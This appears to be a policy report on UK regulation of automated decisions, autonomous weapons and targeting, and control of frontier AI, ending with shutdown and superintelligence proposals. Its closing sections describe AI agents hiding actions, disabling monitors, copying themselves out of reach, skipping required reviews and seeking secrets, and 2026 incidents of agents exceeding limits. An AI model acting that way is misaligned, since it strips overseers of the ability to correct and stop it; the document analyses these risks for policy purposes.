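Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. She is right that most people have lost the right not to be subject to these decisions. But "decimated" goes too far, because sensitive data still has something close to the old protection and the duty to give people information about each decision is now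 explicit.

EPIC, an American privacy group, complained in its response to the ICO that the guidance covers an extremely narrow area, namely decisions that have serious consequences for someone and no meaningful human involvement. The Act sets this scope, so the ICO can do little about it. As a result, software can influence an official heavily, and perhaps wrongly, without the person affected gaining any of the rights in Article 22C.

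In its report's section on the limits of human oversight, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" should not be enough. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee's reasons were that the reviewer may lack the information or the independence to scrutinise the software's output. The committee applied this to human intervention after a decision as well as to involvement beforehand. It connected the problem to the right to an effective remedy, since a claimant does not get one if the person reviewing her appeal approves the original decision without scrutinising it.

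Independence is a useful addition to the ICO's list because it would cover pressure from a manager's targets. According to Mondaq, the committee also wanted people to receive enough information to challenge decisions effectively.

These recommendations don't need an AI Bill, so the government's refusal to commit to one is no reason not to act on them. The committee proposed that ministers use their existing powers to make regulations under the UK GDPR, which could take months, whereas a general Act could take years. Privacy International and other organisations have written to the Prime Minister and the AI minister to object to what they call a continued failure to regulate AI on the basis of human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

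Good regulations would be difficult to write. A minimum of ten minutes per file, for example, would be excessive for a one-page form but too short for a child protection case. Ministers could instead say that involvement is not meaningful if the reviewer can't see the evidence behind a score or, by the organisation's own workload figures, has no time to read it. An inspector could check both conditions from the organisation's records, without guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

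The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, wants separate rules for the workplace. In April 2024 it published a model law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, which Parliament has not passed. Under the bill, employers would have to assess the risks and consult unions before using AI for important decisions about staff or job applicants. People would have a right to a personal explanation and to have a human reconsider the decision. Employees would also be protected against unfair dismissal by AI.

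The union proposal avoids much of the argument about what "meaningful" means, because an employee's rights would not depend on proving that nobody was properly involved. A warehouse worker dismissed after a productivity score could ask for the reasons even if a manager had read the whole file. However, employers would have to explain many more decisions, including ones that a careful manager had made with only a little help from software. That seems reasonable when someone is losing their job, but it would be hard to justify for every change to a rota.

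## Human control over weapons in UK policy

The ICO does not count designing a system as human involvement in the decisions it later makes. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) takes a broader view for weapons. Its policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and a commander can provide this by setting limits on a weapon before launching it. Ministers could change this policy without Parliament's approval.

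### Where people can exercise control

Suppose the army buys a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them. The engineers who design it decide what it classifies as a tank, what it does when the identification is uncertain, and whether it has a radio link. If they leave out the receiver to save weight, commanders will not be able to call the drone back.

Testing shows where the drone makes mistakes and how often. It might pick the wrong object once in 200 attacks on open ground but once in 15 in a town, where it can mistake lorries and skips for targets. A commander who knows both figures can keep it out of towns, but one who knows only the average will trust it too much in the places where most civilians live.

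Military lawyers then decide whether the armed forces may use it. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires this review for every new weapon. In Britain, serving lawyers at the MoD's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre do the reviews, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. Their findings inform the instructions for using each weapon, so a review of the drone could lead to a rule against flying it over built-up areas. But the lawyers depend on the test results, and if engineers later retrain the software, the review no longer describes the weapon in service. The MoD does not normally publish its reviews, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the lawyers have reviewed the retrained weapon.

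The commander limits the kinds of target, the area and the time. The time limit greatly affects how much ground the weapon can cover. In two minutes, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within about 3.3 kilometres, an area of 35 square kilometres. In half an hour it can reach nearly 8,000 square kilometres, which is bigger than Devon, and the commander can't know who is in all of it.

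An operator may also have to confirm the target before the drone strikes. Confirmation requires a working radio link and enough time to look, and the operator may see only what the camera shows. Aborting an attack requires the same link and somebody watching. Designers can partly make up for a lost link by having the drone disarm itself when it leaves its area or runs out of time.

An operator watching two seconds of video is unlikely to notice that engineers trained the software on the wrong vehicles. But good work at the early stages can sometimes make later approval unnecessary, as with the weapon that flies for twenty minutes over empty desert, and British policy relies heavily on that possibility.

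### The 2022 policy

The MoD published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military AI, in June 2022. The paper set out five ethical principles, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and a defined means of controlling them throughout their lives. An annex on lethal autonomous weapons introduced the term "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this could mean people supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it by setting limits on how it operates.

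The policy therefore never required a person to choose or approve every target. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the limit it did set as recognition that there is a line machines should not cross (*New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*), but complained that the policy lacked detail. Article 36 (2023) asked the government to answer specific questions about what human involvement should entail. Ministers had promised to elaborate on the concept, and one written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, strengthened it to "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle".

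An officer cannot tell from either wording what human involvement a given context requires. If a commander launches the tank-hunting drone over farmland for half an hour with no means of recall, he cannot determine from the policy whether he has been involved enough.

The MoD also uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" to define the weapons it promises not to have. In 2024, the UK Government told the United Nations (UN) that it possesses no fully autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that operate without such involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, any weapon stops counting as fully autonomous once the MoD decides that the human role is appropriate. The promise would still rule out a weapon that nobody had set limits for or taken responsibility for, but few armed forces would want such a weapon.

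An earlier definition had a similar effect. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords inquiry describes a doctrine paper, since withdrawn, that defined fully autonomous weapons as machines able to understand higher-level intent. A drone that recognises the outline of a tank doesn't understand intent, so it would have fallen well short of this definition even if it killed people without human approval.

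### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The House of Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, and it published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee thought the government's conduct had not matched its promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible. It asked ministers to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. It suggested defining a fully autonomous system as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator.

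That definition depends on what the weapon does, not on how sophisticated it is or how the MoD judges the human role. A committee witness in a UK Parliament transcript defended the same approach, agreeing with the government that a definition tied to particular technology would soon be out of date. The witness defined the weapons as ones that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. This covers some air defence systems on warships and active protection systems on tanks, as well as landmines, which are a very rudimentary case.

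The government replied in February 2024 that caution was already built into its approach. It declined to adopt a definition and said that existing law prohibited the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. It repeated that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons whatever AI the supporting systems used.

The reply's legal argument is reasonable but limited. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever the weapon. They don't specify who must make those judgements or how long before the attack. The government's refusal to adopt a definition is harder to defend, because the committee's version mentioned no technology that could go out of date. However, a functional definition would have made it awkward to say that Britain has no such weapons, since its warships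 have for decades carried guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically. The government could have acknowledged this and explained why those guns are acceptable, which would have given an example of what "context-appropriate" means.

### JSP 936

In November 2024 the MoD issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal rulebook that people across the armed forces and the department must follow. It turns the 2022 principles into duties for anyone who plans, buys, builds, tests or uses defence AI. Teams have to assess ethical as well as technical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. The main defence organisations have to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee this work.

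JSP 936 is Britain's closest equivalent to the life-cycle control the Lords asked for. For the tank-hunting drone, it should mean that someone records what the software can't recognise, and that a named officer knows about it before a commander receives the weapon. This addresses the responsibility gap between programmers and commanders.

JSP 936 covers everything from logistics software to weapons, so it can't set a minimum time for an operator to approve a strike or a maximum search area for a drone. The MoD enforces it and is also the organisation that wants the weapons. If a British drone hit someone's house by mistake, they could not sue the MoD for breaching JSP 936, although a breach might be useful evidence in a claim on other grounds.

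### Involvement, judgement and control

The American equivalent is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon or require approval of each strike, but the 2023 version sets out more specific procedures than the British policy. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions.

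The International Committee of the Red Cross wants autonomous weapons governed by law instead of policy. It asks states to ban those whose effects people can't predict and those that target people directly. For all others, it wants legal limits on what they can target and on where, for how long and on what scale they can operate, along with effective supervision and a way to deactivate them. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) says that campaigners and many governments also want a duty to keep every permitted system under meaningful human control.

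| | Human role | Weapons ruled out | Approval of every strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy | Context-appropriate involvement | Those without that involvement | Not required |
| US directive | Appropriate levels of judgment | No class as such | Not required |
| Red Cross | Supervision and the ability to intervene, within strict limits | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Not required in all cases |
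| Stop Killer Robots | Meaningful human control | Those that target people or escape meaningful control | Depends on what "meaningful" requires |

"Involvement" is perhaps the weakest of the three nouns, because a person can be involved in something without controlling it, as the benefits officer is. The Red Cross gives the most detail on what the human role requires in practice. It differs most clearly from British policy in its proposed ban on targeting people. British policy applies the same phrase whether a drone targets radar stations or infantry.

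People also use the phrases loosely. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) says in a briefing for parliamentarians that Britain has a policy of "meaningful human control". The MoD avoids that phrase in its own policy wording, so an MP who relied on the briefing might expect more than the MoD has promised.

### Asgard and the targeting web

In mid-January 2026 the MoD named 26 companies that will develop software for Project Asgard, the army's programme to find and strike targets faster and at longer range. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older defence contractors such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general suppliers such as Oracle, BT and Deloitte. The contracts last four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes the products as autonomous targeting systems, while the MoD calls them "decision-supporting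 capabilities". The contract framework covers the "decide" step of the army's "sense, decide and effect" cycle.

The MoD's description seems closer to the published plans. Asgard will feed into a digital targeting web that connects sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The government promised a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ship detects enemy drones heading for a British base and destroys some. The network passes details of the rest to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. A person is in the loop throughout the response to these remaining drones.

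The policy on autonomous weapons may hardly apply to Asgard. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and a program that recommends a target to an officer isn't obviously such a weapon. But if the officer accepts every recommendation, the software is in effect selecting the targets.

The attention an officer can give each target depends on the number of targets and staff. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 500 person-hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Six people could spend less than a minute on each. RUSI argues that faster targeting requires not only new technology but also changes to procedures, training and the delegation of authority, which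 public debate has largely ignored.

Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". Faster targeting can increase civilian casualties, but "inevitably" is too strong. Better sensors might show an officer that a family has moved into a building, and software that does the clerical work could give her more time to think. The effect depends on whether the MoD uses the saved time for checks or for more strikes. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years, which suggests the time will go to more strikes.

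Computer Weekly asked the MoD what it was doing to prevent greater civilian casualties and received no reply. The MoD had said that Asgard had more than £1 billion in funding, though POST says the £1 billion was invested in the whole targeting web.

### The war with Iran and the new American doctrine

American forces recently carried out targeting at this speed in Iran. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with Project Maven to help select targets, and struck 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to Computer Weekly. The strike on the school in Minab came during this campaign.

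The evidence about AI's part in that strike is still incomplete. The school had belonged to a naval compound until 2016, and Amnesty International and the New York Times suggested that American forces had relied on badly outdated information. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, refers to reports that an algorithm identified the target and the people overseeing it missed the error. Computer Weekly says nobody has confirmed whether AI selected the school or, if it did, what people did. A human analyst using the same outdated database could have made the same mistake, so even a finding that AI had picked the target wouldn't show that it caused the error or explain why nobody looked for more recent information.

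In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the doctrine, which anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may force American troops to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes the future.

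### The reported change to British targeting rules

At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, wanted to be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, in exceptional cases. He also said that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

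Carns denied that this contradicted government policy. He was probably right, going by the wording of the 2022 paper, which allows control through limits that people set in advance. If the MoD requires a person to choose every target, that requirement comes from practice, from orders for particular operations or from ministers' more reassuring statements, so officials could drop it without changing the published policy. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that removing people from targeting decisions would considerably strain existing legal frameworks.

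The report does not show that the MoD has changed its rules. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister over the summer, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months. The new government has kept the official phrase and spent heavily. War on the Rocks puts planned investment in autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. In August, Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The data could make British weapons better at recognising targets, though mostly the kinds of targets found in Ukraine and in the kinds of landscape found there.

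### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and several other news reports described the attack as fully autonomous. Their accounts come from a New York Times investigation. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

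Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that human operators chose a petrol station as the target and launched the drone towards it. Software on board, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear a block of flats on its way, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

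There is good evidence that the drone could select a target by itself. Investigators recovered a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer, so they could read its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Ukrainian air defence officials said the drones in the group emitted no radio traffic, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that they had no remote-control antennas, another sign that they flew without a pilot.

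The evidence that the software chose the final target on this flight is more indirect. It depends on what the hardware could do and on the missing radio signals, and it comes largely from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. It is still much better than a manufacturer's brochure. War on the Rocks overstates the weapon's autonomy when it describes "no human involvement", because people chose the place and the kind of object to attack. The three people who died were killed because the drone could not fly round a building, not because the software chose them.

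The reports of Ukraine's own autonomous attacks depend more on testimony. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the country's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. This is consistent with an account New Scientist published from a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. Fedorov was in a position to know, and he was describing his own side's conduct. But he had reason to make Ukrainian technology sound advanced, and no one has published wreckage or flight data that outsiders could use to confirm the strikes.

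### What states agreed in Geneva

Britain long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government rejected binding rules that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest, because it thought the laws of war already provided a robust framework. Its position softened in stages. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, said in October 2024 that Britain had joined a consensus in 2023 to let an expert group draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024).

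The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of December 2025, characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person. This is close to the functional definition that the Lords committee wanted and the British government refused. The draft opened with the caveat that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

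Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that, at talks in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that don't allow for "meaningful human control or CAHJC". CAHJC stands for context-appropriate human judgement and control, a compromise that combines Britain's "context-appropriate", the United States' "judgement" and campaigners' "control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

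In October the UN General Assembly backed a draft resolution calling on the convention's members to negotiate further rules. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* gives the vote as 163 to five, with nine abstentions. Britain was not among the five opponents, which were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The same month, the Foreign Office answered a question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Its reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed UN discussions, NATO work and an international process on responsible military AI, but mentioned no binding rule that Britain wanted.

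The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

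The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker agreement. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

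Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus on a UN document about autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, which relays a report in the UK Defence Journal. He said states would consider how the existing laws of war apply to these weapons, what would help countries implement those laws, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. They would then recommend a legal form. Pollard repeated that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets need human involvement.

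Britain has therefore agreed to help prepare an instrument, but not that the instrument should be legally binding or add to existing law. Two years of work could produce a protocol with prohibitions, or a political declaration that restates states' existing duties. The agreement doesn't settle whether to ban weapons that target people, or how much human control the permitted weapons would need.

Joining the consensus was also a fairly easy step for Britain. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel could have blocked the mandate. None of them did, although all three had voted against the resolution a month earlier. Any of them could use the same rule to stop a binding protocol in 2028. The clearest change in Britain's position is that it now treats a binding protocol as a possible outcome, whereas it used to say new binding rules were unnecessary.

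### If adversaries take the human out

The main argument for letting British weapons attack without human approval is that opponents will do so anyway, and a force that waits for approval will lose. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* records a Commons question that quoted the defence review's warning that competitors are unlikely to follow common ethical standards. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia suggests the warning is correct, at least for Russia.

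Requiring human approval for attacks would not necessarily put Britain at a disadvantage, even against an enemy with lower standards. An attack on a fixed ammunition depot can usually wait an hour while somebody checks a recent photograph. Requiring approval is a much greater disadvantage when a missile is seconds away, or when jamming cuts the link to a drone on its final approach. Semafor reported that Ukrainian drones increasingly choose their own targets when their link is jammed. Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy than the enemy's low standards, because even an enemy that was scrupulous about its own weapons could jam the link.

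Britain's obligations to civilians do not change with an enemy's conduct. Pollard, answering in the Commons as armed forces minister, called compliance with the laws of war "absolutely essential" as AI-enabled weapons become more common. Military need can therefore justify removing final human approval only if the attack would still be lawful without it.

Supporters of greater autonomy can reply that people keep control through the limits they set in advance. An operator might see three tanks in a field, confirm that nobody else is near, and send a drone that may attack only tanks, only in that field and only for the next two minutes. If jamming cuts the link after one minute, the drone completes an attack that a person has already decided on in every important respect. Requiring a second approval would protect hardly anyone and would make the drone useless against an enemy with a cheap jammer.

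The Russian drone also had narrow limits. People had sent it to one petrol station, and its software looked for particular kinds of object. Even within those limits, it carried explosives over a city, next to a block of flats that it could not avoid. Having an operator approve the final aim point would not have saved the three people, because the drone never reached that point. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building, and a planner who took the risk to the residents seriously could have refused to launch.

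Limits on a weapon preserve human control when the person who sets them knows what is in the area, has test results showing what the weapon can handle there, and keeps the flight short enough for that information to stay accurate. The weapon must also stay within the limits. In May 2026, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country, by mistake.

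Advance limits work much less well for weapons that target people. A tank in an empty field will almost certainly still be a lawful target two minutes later, but a soldier may surrender in two seconds or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then forbids attacking him. A boundary on a map can't account for that, and a drone that can't recognise surrender would kill him without breaking any limit its commander had set. The Red Cross's proposed ban covers this case, while British policy leaves it to whoever decides what is appropriate in the context.

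## Keeping the most capable AI systems under human control

A commander who sends a drone over an empty field controls it through limits that he expects it to obey. Nobody can be sure that a frontier AI system will obey its limits. Developers now offer models as agents that can write and run code, use online services and work for hours without further instructions, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do to finish a task. The legal test for a benefits claim is whether a person properly reviewed the decision, but control of these models raises the more basic question of whether people can direct, correct and stop them.

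The government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) set out its concerns about human control of AI in a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its view that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people taking part, has come a lot closer in recent months. It believes capabilities could outrun oversight, but says it remains highly uncertain about this.

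### Passive and active loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system in two ways. In *passive* loss of control, they stop supervising it. Suppose a bank has AI agents maintain its software. At first its engineers read every change. After a year with few mistakes, they read one in fifty, and the bank stops replacing engineers who leave. The agents have never resisted anybody, but if the bank wanted to take the work back, it would have no engineers who understood the code.

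In *active* loss of control, an AI system undermines human supervision, for example by hiding what it has done, disabling a monitor or copying itself to a computer that its operators can't reach. Even without malice or consciousness, a system rewarded in training for finishing tasks can learn to get round any restriction in its way.

Passive loss of control is mostly a management problem. The law can treat it like other kinds of neglect, by requiring enough staff, proper records and a fallback. Active loss of control is harder to regulate because the system might interfere with the safeguards, including the logs and the off switch.

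Inattention also makes it easier for a system to escape supervision. In *Cyber security*, Miller says that when his firm, HelmGuard, started monitoring its own agents, it found that they had skipped required reviews and that one had tried to obtain secrets from live systems, all 50 to 100 steps into a task. He thinks the firm would almost certainly have missed this without monitoring. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject, and one firm's experience can't show how common the problem is.

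### The incidents of 2026 and ControlAI's campaign

In several incidents during 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some got into other organisations' systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the incidents had damaged trust in AI. MPs and peers also cited them when they asked for new powers.

The campaign for those powers had begun by November 2025, when a peer asked Baroness Lloyd about superintelligence. She replied that the government had to take the possibility seriously, but pointed to existing regulation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, another speaker in the Lords asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

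Much of the pressure comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of the same threat. It backed Alex Sobel's proposal for an emergency shutdown power. It also drafted the superintelligence ban he introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

Campaign groups often draft bills for backbench MPs, and that is no reason to reject one. But Sobel also sits on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has proposed its own ban, so the three proposals are slightly weaker evidence of independent agreement in Parliament than they first appear. He is only one of the committee's members, though, and they come from several parties and took their own evidence.

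Some of the warnings came from inside the industry. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a personal judgement, and nobody can measure such a probability. But ministers could hardly dismiss it, because his job is to make these systems safe.

### The shutdown amendments

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services, such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would give a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Sobel proposed the amendment, and eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

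Before giving the order, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, whether it acted by itself or a person was using it;
- the result is reasonably likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

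Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence, and the minister could then have the premises closed or the systems turned off. The operator could ask the High Court to cancel that action or award compensation. Within seven days of any shutdown order, the minister would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate.

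Read literally, the amendment's power would not apply if a developer's unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked a power company. The amendment covers AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, defined as systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, and an unreleased model is available to neither. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording doesn't support his claim, because the minister could act only after a network had been compromised, and only if the system responsible was already available to users.

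It would also only have allowed ministers to create the powers through regulations. A government that disliked the idea could have left them unused.

The Commons sent the bill to the Lords without Sobel's clause. Sobel encouraged peers in a PoliticsHome article to take the idea forward in the autumn, and Lord Clement-Jones tabled a version in September. His version would let the government shut down data centres in response to a national security threat, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" and argued that ministers have no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown.

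### The government's refusal and its own amendment

The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" the same month. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The spokesperson said that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for developing their products safely.

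This is true, but the amendments were not meant to stop AI everywhere. Ministers likewise need the power to close British airspace, even though closing it doesn't stop aircraft flying over France. A better objection is that a data centre may hold a hospital's records as well as the dangerous AI system, so closing it could cause some of the disruption that the power was meant to prevent. Sobel's amendment partly addresses this by allowing the minister to turn off one AI system and leave the rest of the building running. A second objection is that an emergency channel into every large data centre would be an attractive target for hackers, who might forge an order.

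Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were considering narrower, targeted measures on national security. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill that would help it understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

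Miller explains that the bill's new AI clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. The clause applies only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the agent. He objects that a firm can't lose oversight it never had. A court might read the words more broadly, but the weakness is real, because a company that never supervised its agents is a clear case of passive loss of control. Firms would still report near misses voluntarily. When the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

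The bill was still not law on 1 December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the government will pass it, and says organisations covered by the new rules will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules do not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only a further amendment committing them to review whether to include those services. This gap is awkward because the Department for Work and Pensions had to take services offline in November after an attack that Burnham said AI had assisted.

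### Powers for the AI Security Institute

Ministers need to know what a model can do before they can use any of these powers sensibly, but AISI sees models only when developers agree to share them. That cooperation looks less dependable than it did in the spring. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but according to LBC, the Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 and offered it only to vetted American organisations.

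Clement-Jones also proposed a clause, titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", to give the institute statutory powers (House of Lords, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). These powers would turn the institute from a research body into a regulator that could set requirements for developers, check whether they met them and take action against those that didn't.

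The business committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Unlike a minister under Sobel's amendment, it could act without waiting for an attack on a network.

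Giving enforcement powers to the AI Security Institute (AISI) would be quicker than creating a separate regulator because the experts already work there. But a company's engineers may speak less freely to an institute that can punish their employer. AISI would also have to judge its own earlier advice if a model it had found acceptable later caused harm. A separate regulator would avoid both problems, though it would compete with AISI for a small number of specialists. Either body would need a legal right to examine models before release, so Parliament could give AISI that right first and decide later which body should hold the enforcement powers.

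### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel presented his bill on 8 September 2026, telling the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. The bill is based on ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, whereas most definitions compare a machine's abilities with a person's. Under the draft, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

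The definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, and it won't go out of date when developers find new ways to build AI. But it doesn't require the system to act by itself, so it might cover a hacking tool that let a criminal gang disable police computers, even though the gang would be in full control. It would not cover a model that had escaped from its developer but posed no threat to national security.

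The draft also restricts steps that might lead to a model capable of defeating the army, because nobody can safely test whether a model has that ability. It names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently, which includes cases where a person's role is nominal or falls short of "meaningful human direction or control". Data protection law uses a version of this human control test to decide when people get extra rights, while the draft uses one to identify dangerous systems.

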